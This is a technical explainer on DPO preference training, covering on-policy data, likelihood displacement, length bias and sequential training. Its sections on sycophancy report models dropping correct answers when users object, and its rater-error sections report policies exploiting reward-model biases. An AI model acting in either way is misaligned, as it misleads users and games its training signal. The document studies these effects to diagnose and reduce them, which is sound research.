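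Sun and colleagues describe this as two stages, where a model first needs diverse responses to learn what the rater prefers and then needs high-quality ones. To separate the effect of quality from that of being on-policy, they also trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better but less varied than UltraFeedback's. When training started from the SFT model, these pairs added only 5.4 points, about the same as Zephyr's own responses. After a round on UltraFeedback, they added 8.6 points, compared with 12.5 for Zephyr's own responses and 3.0 for more off-policy training on UltraFeedback. So better responses from another model could provide much, but not all, of the second-round gain.

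These results seem to conflict with those of Tajwar and colleagues, who found on-policy sampling most useful when good responses were unlikely under the starting model. The tasks probably explain the difference. When shorter responses are preferred, almost any set of samples contains some that are a little shorter than the rest, so the policy can improve step by step. A weak chat model may write no response worth imitating, while UltraFeedback contains responses from much stronger models.

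### A test before sampling at scale

Sun and colleagues propose a test for choosing which data to use. For each prompt, a rater compares each of two responses from the model with each of two from the off-policy dataset, making four comparisons. The test selects the dataset for training if its responses win more than half of the comparisons, and the model's own responses otherwise.

The test comes from a more abstract question, which is whether the model or the dataset's source ranks responses more like the rater does. If we assume that each gives a higher probability to its own responses than to the other's, its agreement with the rater is its win rate, meaning how often the rater prefers its responses.

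The model's share of wins was 62% for Llama at the start, 40% for Zephyr and 22 to 35% for the other three. (The paper's formula for this score swaps the two sources, but its table and algorithm match the description here.) The test picked the better data in 14 of 15 cases (five models, each with three starting points). The exception was Zephyr after an on-policy round. Zephyr's responses won 58% of comparisons under PairRM but only 46% in a length-controlled comparison, so PairRM may have scored them higher for being longer.

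The test needs little compute, because 300 prompts give a standard error of at most about three percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish Zephyr's 40% from 50%. The result depends on the dataset as well as the model. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and UltraFeedback's responses mostly come from 2023 models, so a current model would probably beat those responses more often.

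The test doesn't guarantee a stable run. With SLiC-HF, a different preference loss, on-policy training after an off-policy round cut Llama's win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%, although the test had favoured on-policy data.

### Mixing in a small share

A developer can mix sources within one dataset. Pan and colleagues replaced part of their UltraFeedback pairs with partly on-policy ones. For 10% or 20% of the prompts, the SFT model wrote eight responses, and a reward model picked the best. If that response scored higher than the original chosen response, it became the new chosen response and the original became the rejected one. Otherwise, it replaced the original rejected response.

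| Chosen responses | On-policy share | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0% | 34.5 | 80.8 | 76.9 | 58.6 |
| Good | 10% | 39.4 | 82.2 | 76.7 | 56.7 |
| Good | 20% | 39.2 | 81.9 | 76.2 | 56.4 |
| Poor | 0% | 25.8 | 79.3 | 76.5 | 56.1 |
| Poor | 10% | 27.7 | 80.0 | 76.3 | 56.2 |
| Poor | 20% | 27.4 | 79.6 | 76.5 | 56.2 |

When the chosen responses were good, a 10% share added 4.9 points on AlpacaEval 2, and doubling the share added nothing more. When they were poor, a 10% share added 1.9 points. That 1.9 may be an overestimate, because the baseline of 25.8 matches the score of a run whose chosen responses came from a lower tier than those in the mixtures. Compared with the run that used the matching tier, which scored 26.7, the gain is 1.0.

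Where the original chosen responses were good, the model's own response probably became the rejected one in most of the new pairs. The gain more likely comes from pairing the policy's own typical answers with better ones than simply from having better rejected responses. In the earlier experiment by Pan and colleagues, better off-policy rejected responses did not raise the score. Using the model's own responses lowered the TruthfulQA score by about two points.

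They did not test larger shares, citing *Tulu 3* among others for the risk that too much on-policy data makes training unstable.

### When only the rejected responses are on-policy

A developer with excellent responses from people or a stronger model might use them as the chosen responses and sample every rejected response from the current policy. Pan and colleagues show that training on these pairs is almost the same as SFT on the chosen responses.

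The probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to one, so raising some must lower others. For responses sampled from the policy itself, the average gradient of the log-probability is therefore zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\,\pi(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0 .$$

At the start of DPO, every pair has a weight of one half. The rejected responses cancel out on average, and what remains is β/2 times the SFT gradient on the chosen responses. As the margins grow, the weights begin to differ, and to a first approximation this adds a penalty for leaving the reference model:

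$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big[-\mathbb{E}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big].$$

The approximation holds while βΔ is small. A small β does not ensure this, because the margin Δ can grow large during a long training run. The rejected responses also have to be fresh and unselected. If a rater picks the worst of several samples, the rejected responses no longer cancel.

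In the experiment, online DPO with fixed chosen responses scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback, and SFT on the same chosen responses scored 35.8%. After training on Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, they scored 19.0% and 18.7%. On the four fixed tests, the two methods' scores differed by less than a point with either dataset. DPO was slightly ahead in nine of the ten comparisons, so the methods perform similarly but perhaps not identically.

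Sampling responses from the model throughout training helped little here. On UltraFeedback, ordinary DPO with the same chosen responses and fixed, low-quality rejected ones scored 36.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and did better than online DPO on all four fixed tests. The 10% mixture scored 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2, higher than both ordinary and online DPO.

None of this applies to iterative DPO, where the policy writes both responses and the rater decides which is better. Write W(y) for the probability that response y beats another sample from the same policy. If the developer pairs samples at random, the average gradient at the first update is

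$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-2\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(W(y)-\tfrac12\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)\Big].$$

Training raises the probability of a response that beats 80% of the model's other responses as strongly as it lowers the probability of one that beats only 20%. This is a reinforcement-learning update with the win rate as the reward. The chosen responses no longer set the target, and the model can keep improving as long as the rater can distinguish its better responses from its worse ones.

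### The cost of sampling and the rater's faults

DPO was originally appealing because it needed no generation during training, and using on-policy data gives up part of that advantage. For the 41,633 prompts that Pan and colleagues used, the 10% mixture required about 33,000 new responses and as many reward-model scores. Sampling eight responses to every prompt would require 333,000 responses, and three such rounds would require about a million. Human ratings would be far too expensive at that scale, so in practice repeated sampling relies on an automatic rater.

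Repeated sampling also gives the policy more chances to exploit the rater's errors. Suppose eight responses vary in quality with a standard deviation of 1, and the rater's errors have the same spread. The top-scoring response will appear about 2.0 above average, but its true quality will be only about 1.0 above. Random errors largely cancel across prompts, but a consistent bias builds up because training on it makes the policy write more responses with the favoured feature, and the rater again picks the most extreme of them.

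Tang and colleagues found that, because the training signal was imperfect, the policy's win rate under the golden preference model rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the SFT model. This happened in both online and offline runs, but online training reached a higher peak. The decline is therefore a reason to stop training in time, not to avoid on-policy data.

The runs by Sun and colleagues may show an early sign of such a bias. Llama's responses became 29% longer after two on-policy rounds and 10% shorter after two off-policy rounds. The on-policy model still had the higher win rate after correcting for length, so its gain did not come only from longer responses.

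A second rater that is not used for labelling can help show when to stop. If the first rater's scores rise from one round to the next while the second rater's scores fall, the policy is probably learning the first rater's faults, and the developer should go back to the previous round's checkpoint.

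## What else does a model pick up from preference pairs?

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected log-ratios, so it permits likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response becomes less likely during training. A policy with log-ratios of −5 for the chosen response and −15 for the rejected one has the same loss as one with +2 and −8, although the first makes the chosen response about 148 times less likely than before training and the second makes it about seven times more likely. In the first case, the lost probability goes to other responses, which may be better or worse than the chosen one.

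Preference pairs can also change how long a model's responses are and how readily it gives in to a user, even if no pair is about either.

### Displacement with a single pair

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied likelihood displacement in the simplest possible case. Their prompts asked whether the model agrees with a statement, and each answer was one token. After SFT on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

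| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another spelling of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
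| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

Earlier papers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interactions between many examples or the SFT stage. But displacement occurred even with a single preference pair whose responses were one token each, and also without SFT, so none of these causes is necessary.

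The explanation lies in the model's last layer. The model turns the text so far into a vector h, and gives each token z a score (its logit) equal to the inner product of h with that token's own vector W_z. To widen the margin, training moves h in the direction W_w − W_l, the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. The logit of any token z then changes in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\;W_w-W_l\rangle .$$

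In a simple example, three tokens have two-dimensional vectors: No is (−1, 0), Never is (−1.2, 0.5) and Yes is (1, 0). The first coordinate stands for agreement and the second for emphasis. No minus Never is (0.2, −0.5), because the subtraction removes most of the negative meaning that the two tokens share. Adding this difference to the hidden state h lowers the logit of No by 0.2 and that of Never by 0.49, and raises that of Yes by 0.2. If the probabilities start at 85% for No, 10% for Yes and 5% for Never, adding five times the difference changes them to 53%, 46% and 1%. The model now prefers No to Never more strongly, as intended, but it has also become much more likely to answer Yes.

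For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^{2},$$

where H_w and H_l are the sums of the vectors h over all tokens of the chosen and the rejected response. A higher score means more similar responses, and the theory predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. To test this, they ranked the UltraFeedback pairs by score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher a group's score, the further the chosen responses fell. In groups with low scores, their probability rose.

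This finding does not necessarily conflict with Huang and Goyal's advice to prefer pairs with few edits between the responses, because edit distance did not predict displacement. The number of words that differ between two responses does not determine how similar the resulting vectors are.

### How training on refusals can weaken them

Displacement is often harmless in general chat training, where the responses that gain probability may be as good as the chosen one. Razin and colleagues looked for a harmful case and found one in safety training.

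In one experiment, researchers sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse, using the model to be trained. A judge model labelled refusals as better than compliance, and a small preference model chose between the responses when both refused or both complied. The starting models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals. Training the models to make the rejected refusal less likely also made them less likely to refuse in general. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar falls on held-out prompts.

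One remedy is to add an SFT term to the loss, which directly raises the likelihood of the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)-\lambda\log\pi(y_w\mid x).$$

This distinguishes the two policies described at the start of the section. With λ = 0.05, the loss is 0.35 higher when the chosen response has a log-ratio of −5 than when it has one of +2. λ should be compared with β/2, the strength of the DPO loss's push on each response's log-probability at the first update. If β is 0.1, λ = 0.05 doubles the upward push on the chosen response and leaves the downward push on the rejected one unchanged.

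The SFT term prevented the fall in refusals. Razin and colleagues raised the refusal rate further by filtering the data down to the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but when they kept more, refusals fell again.

Training only on pairs with two refusals, or only on pairs with two compliant responses, lowered the refusal rate as much as training on the full dataset did. The smaller amount of data does not explain the drop, because fewer updates would at most have left the rate unchanged. The cause is therefore pairs whose two responses are too similar. The loss allows this damage because it does not account for the chosen response's own probability.

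Razin and colleagues also trained on a "gold" set for the same benchmark, made up of human-labelled responses from a range of base and safety-trained models. The chosen responses became more likely, and refusals did not fall. Safety data from several models is therefore not harmful in itself, and in this case it worked better than the model's own responses.

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, the general-purpose Tülu 3 mixture, which draws on many models, also weakened the student's resistance to attacks, though less than pairs from two Qwen models did. These datasets differ from the gold set in prompts, labels and purpose, so the results do not show that the number of models was the cause. For safety pairs, the number of models probably matters less than having one response that refuses and one that complies.

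### Pushing down unlikely responses

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a *squeezing effect*, in which lowering the probability of an already unlikely rejected response moves probability to whatever the model was most likely to produce.

The effect follows from how a softmax turns logits into probabilities. One gradient step of size s that lowers the log-probability of token d changes the logit of each token i by

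$$s\,\big(\pi_i-\mathbf{1}[i=d]\big).$$

Token d's logit falls by almost s if the token is unlikely. Every other token's logit rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of them rises most. The table shows one large step (s = 2) on four tokens.

| Token | Before | After lowering D | After lowering A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 75% | 29% |
| B | 30% | 21% | 59% |
| C | 9% | 4% | 12% |
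| D | 1% | 0.05% | 1% |

Lowering D frees less than one percentage point of probability, yet A gains 15 points, nearly all of them from B and C. Training against D would therefore make B less likely even if B were a good answer. Lowering A, which the model often produces, spreads probability to the other tokens instead.

When the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text, the upward push on the chosen token cancels the terms in π_i, and there is no squeezing. But two responses usually diverge within a few words. After that, each rejected token follows text that does not occur in the chosen response, so nothing cancels the downward push on it.

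Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from HH or UltraFeedback, and tracked the probability of many other responses to the same prompts. During DPO, the chosen responses, the rejected ones, rephrasings of both and even unrelated sentences all became less likely. However, the total log-probability of the model's top-ranked tokens at each position in the chosen response rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses themselves by less, from −130 to −90. When this much probability is concentrated on the top-ranked tokens, the model is more likely to repeat itself.

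Their unusual remedy is to include the rejected responses in SFT, so that these responses are no longer unlikely when DPO begins to lower their probability. Two LLM judges compared the resulting models with models trained the ordinary way.

| DPO epochs | Win rate, ChatGPT as judge | Win rate, Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

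The extended SFT made the model slightly worse before DPO, so the later gain does not come from a better starting point. The size of that gain is uncertain because the judges differ by up to 14 points. The models are also small and old and were trained for several epochs, and a current recipe with one epoch may benefit less.

Squeezing helps explain why on-policy data often work better, because a model's own samples are rarely unlikely. But Razin and colleagues still found severe displacement with on-policy refusal pairs. Sampling from the model guards against rejected responses that are too unlikely, but the two responses in a pair can still be too similar.

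Two later papers examine which updates cause the squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which covers models that process images as well as text, attributes it to easy rejected responses, whose gradient stays large and noisy although the pair's loss is already small. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes it to the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, and proposes an optimisation method that favours flatter regions.

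Displacement can occur without a high learning rate. The theory of Razin and colleagues assumes infinitely small steps, and the probability of the chosen response can still fall. More training makes the fall worse, as Ren and Sutherland's runs show. A lower rate or a shorter run should therefore limit the fall, but it also limits the margin, so a useful test of the learning rate would compare runs that have reached the same margin.

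### Length

A response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so a longer response has more terms. Suppose the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.02. The log-ratios are then 6 and 2, and the margin of 4 comes entirely from the difference in length.

DPO changes the length of the model's responses mainly through the token that ends a response. It lowers that token's probability at the point where the rejected response stopped. If the rejected response is usually the shorter of the pair, the model learns not to stop that early.

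DPO learns this kind of preference quickly. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two sets of pairs made from HelpSteer2's ratings, one for verbosity and one for coherence. After about 70 updates on the verbosity pairs, the model had moved towards the chosen response in 86% of held-out pairs, compared with 66% after about 60 updates on the coherence pairs. Verbosity is easier to recognise than coherence, and with the standard loss it also produces larger margins.

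In the example with 300 and 100 tokens, length-normalised DPO gives both responses an average of 0.02 and a margin of zero, so a uniform rise no longer lowers the loss. But the normalised loss still contains a signal about length. With β = 5, lowering the log-probability of the rejected response's final token by 1 adds 5/100 = 0.05 to the scaled margin, compared with 0.1 in the standard loss with β = 0.1. Normalisation also doesn't prevent displacement, because the loss still depends only on a difference.

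It is hard to say how much normalisation has helped in recent recipes. Curci and colleagues chose it because, citing *Tulu 3*, they say it does better than the original loss and reduces length bias. But the small search for Tülu 3 did not isolate the effect of the loss. With the same learning rate and three epochs, the normalised loss with β = 5 did worse than the standard loss, and it reached its best score only when the developers cut training to one epoch.

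SimPO also averages over tokens, but its lead over DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 was within the noise in the carefully tuned comparison of eight methods. The length preference comes from the data and the standard loss adds to it, but the argument for length normalisation relies more on the algebra than on measured gains.

Using shorter chosen responses to teach concision may make the model less likely to produce those responses. Razin and colleagues found that the rejected response is often the longer one in pairs with high CHES scores. The vectors h of different responses nearly always have positive inner products, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms to the score. A developer who shortens the chosen responses should therefore monitor their log-probability during training.

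### Sycophancy from neutral pairs

In the pairs discussed so far, the two responses differ in the property that the model picks up. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where no such difference is visible. The paper studies sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives a correct answer and then abandons it because the user objects.

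Each model in the study received 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all the models could answer, and then one of eleven objections to its answer, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that a textbook disagrees. The rate of sycophantic agreement is the share of conversations in which the model switches to a wrong answer. For Olmo 3 7B Instruct, this rate was 12.5% after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after the final stage of reinforcement learning.

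Olmo 3's preference data contain 125,000 delta-learning pairs, in which the chosen response comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, and 125,000 pairs in which a GPT model judged responses from a pool of 23 models. Training on the judged pairs alone gave a rate of 21.1%, compared with 38.1% for the delta-learning pairs alone.

The proposed mechanism builds on Pan and colleagues' result that DPO favours responses in proportion to how much more common they are among the chosen responses than the rejected ones. If model C writes all the chosen responses and model R all the rejected ones, DPO moves the student towards whatever C does more often than R. Qwen3-32B gave in to 13.6% of the challenges and Qwen3-0.6B to 0.6%, so the student should become more sycophantic. Blank and colleagues predict the student's rate from ln(s_C/s_R), the log-ratio of the two teachers' rates.

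They trained 15 more students on the same prompts, with responses from different pairs of Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 models. Across all pairs, the log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. The table shows a selection, including the cases that fit worst.

| Chosen over rejected | Teachers' rates | Log-ratio | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 13.6%, 0.6% | 3.1 | 38.1% |
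| Qwen3 14B over 0.6B | 5.3%, 0.6% | 2.2 | 36.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B over 32B | 46.4%, 27.1% | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| Qwen3 4B over 14B | 6.7%, 5.3% | 0.2 | 6.6% |
| None (SFT checkpoint) | – | – | 12.5% |
| Qwen3 14B over 4B | 5.3%, 6.7% | −0.2 | 24.5% |
| OLMo 2 32B over 7B | 27.1%, 46.4% | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B over 32B | 0.6%, 13.6% | −3.1 | 0.6% |

Larger models in the study were often more sycophantic, so the log-ratio might only reflect a difference in size. The OLMo 2 pairs are evidence against this, because the smaller model is more sycophantic and choosing its responses raised the student's rate. But the pairs from Qwen3 14B and 4B support the size explanation. The 14B model is slightly less sycophantic, yet preferring its responses doubled the student's rate, and preferring the 4B model's responses halved it. So the log-ratio is a good predictor on average but doesn't fully explain the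 effect.

The result for the reversed Qwen3 pairs also needs careful interpretation. The student that learned to prefer the 0.6B model's responses almost never gave in, but it also became worse at the questions, with 39.3% correct on the full test instead of 56.3%. The software found no answer choice in about a fifth of its responses to that test.

The clearest evidence that the responses cause the increase in sycophancy comes from a test on a second model, Tülu 3 8B. Training on its original, judged preference data lowered sycophantic agreement from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%.

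The loss matters as well. SFT on the chosen responses alone raised Olmo 3's rate to 21.3%, an increase a little under half as large as DPO's. Six other preference losses, including KTO, IPO and SimPO, gave rates between 32.4% and 44.5%, though the highest figures are less reliable because some of these models often failed to give a readable answer to the challenge. The demonstrated cause is therefore the choice of models that write the responses, combined with any loss that contrasts them, and isn't specific to DPO.

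Blank and colleagues then searched the data for the pairs responsible.

- Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn. Of these, 11 involve a user correcting a fact, and in none of them does the model give up a correct answer.
- An LLM judge found that 5.9% of chosen and 6.4% of rejected responses agreed with an opinion in the prompt. When just one of the two endorsed a false claim, it was the chosen response only 10.6% of the time.
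- They ranked the pairs by how closely the difference between the two responses, inside the model, resembled the change that DPO had made. Removing the top 60,000 pairs did not reduce sycophancy, although the same method had worked for another unwanted behaviour.
- Training on the 25,000 delta-learning pairs that should teach sycophancy most strongly had no more effect than training on 25,000 random ones, with Olmo 3's settings.

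The effect seems to come from small contributions across the whole dataset. When training used random subsets of the delta-learning pairs, the rate was 14.3% for 10,000 pairs, 27.3% for 50,000 and 33.0% for 100,000. Larger subsets also involve more updates, about 80 for the smallest and 780 for the largest if the batch size was Olmo 3's 128, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more data from that of longer training.

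The formula explains why the student should move towards the more sycophantic teacher on conversations like those in the test, but the preference pairs contain almost no such conversations. The student must generalise from other differences between the teachers' ordinary answers, and nobody has identified which ones.

The size of the effect also depends on how the user challenges the model. When the user named a specific wrong option, the model already gave in 97.5% of the time after SFT, and 96.7% after DPO. DPO made the model give in to vaguer objections that it had previously resisted.

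Blank and colleagues recommend using chosen and rejected responses from models with similar rates of sycophancy, which in practice means having a judge select from a large pool. This is sensible, but the pairs from Qwen3 14B and 4B show that using similar teachers doesn't always work. Testing the student before and after DPO is safer and takes much less compute than the training run.

### A second round of DPO on different preferences

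Developers sometimes train a model on new preferences after it has already been through DPO. Bhandari and colleagues tested what happens to the earlier preferences. They trained LoRA adapters on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages with different goals, and used the model from the end of the first stage as the reference model for the second. The table gives the share of held-out pairs for the first goal on which the trained model favours the chosen response more than the original model does. A model that has learned nothing would score 50%.

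| Dataset | First goal, then second | After the first stage | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | Harmless, then helpful | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| HH | Helpful, then harmless | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 67.3% | 57.4% |
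| UltraFeedback | Instruction following, then honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instruction following | 82.4% | 84.1% |

The second stage weakened the first set of preferences in five of the eight cases but never erased them. How much survived depended on the data. On UltraFeedback, instruction following and honesty overlap so much that training on instruction following alone gave 84.3% on honesty, and a second stage improved both. On HH, training for harmlessness alone lowered helpfulness to 38.1%, so the two goals conflict in that dataset.

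An average can hide such a loss. When training on harmlessness followed training on helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF, the mean scaled margin for helpfulness rose from 0.62 to 1.23, while the share of pairs that had moved in the right direction fell by ten percentage points. A minority of pairs with very large margins had raised the mean.

Bhandari and colleagues doubt that the two goals' gradients directly oppose each other, because the cosine between them was always close to zero (−0.007 to +0.028). This is weak evidence. The adapters have 84 million parameters, and in so many dimensions even gradients that conflict in ways that matter can be almost perpendicular. Whatever the angle, the HH results show that the two goals conflict in the outcome.

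The relation between the two sets of preferences is the best-supported cause of the differences in the table. Training settings may also contribute, because the runs differed in length. One stage took about 280 updates on HH, 60 to 70 on HelpSteer2 and, with a batch size of 8, about 875 on UltraFeedback. The scores also come from fixed pairs rather than the model's own responses, so they may not match what a user would notice. Training on both sets mixed together would show how much of the loss comes from training on them one after the other. Until a developer has made that comparison, mixing some of the earlier pairs into the second stage is an easy precaution.
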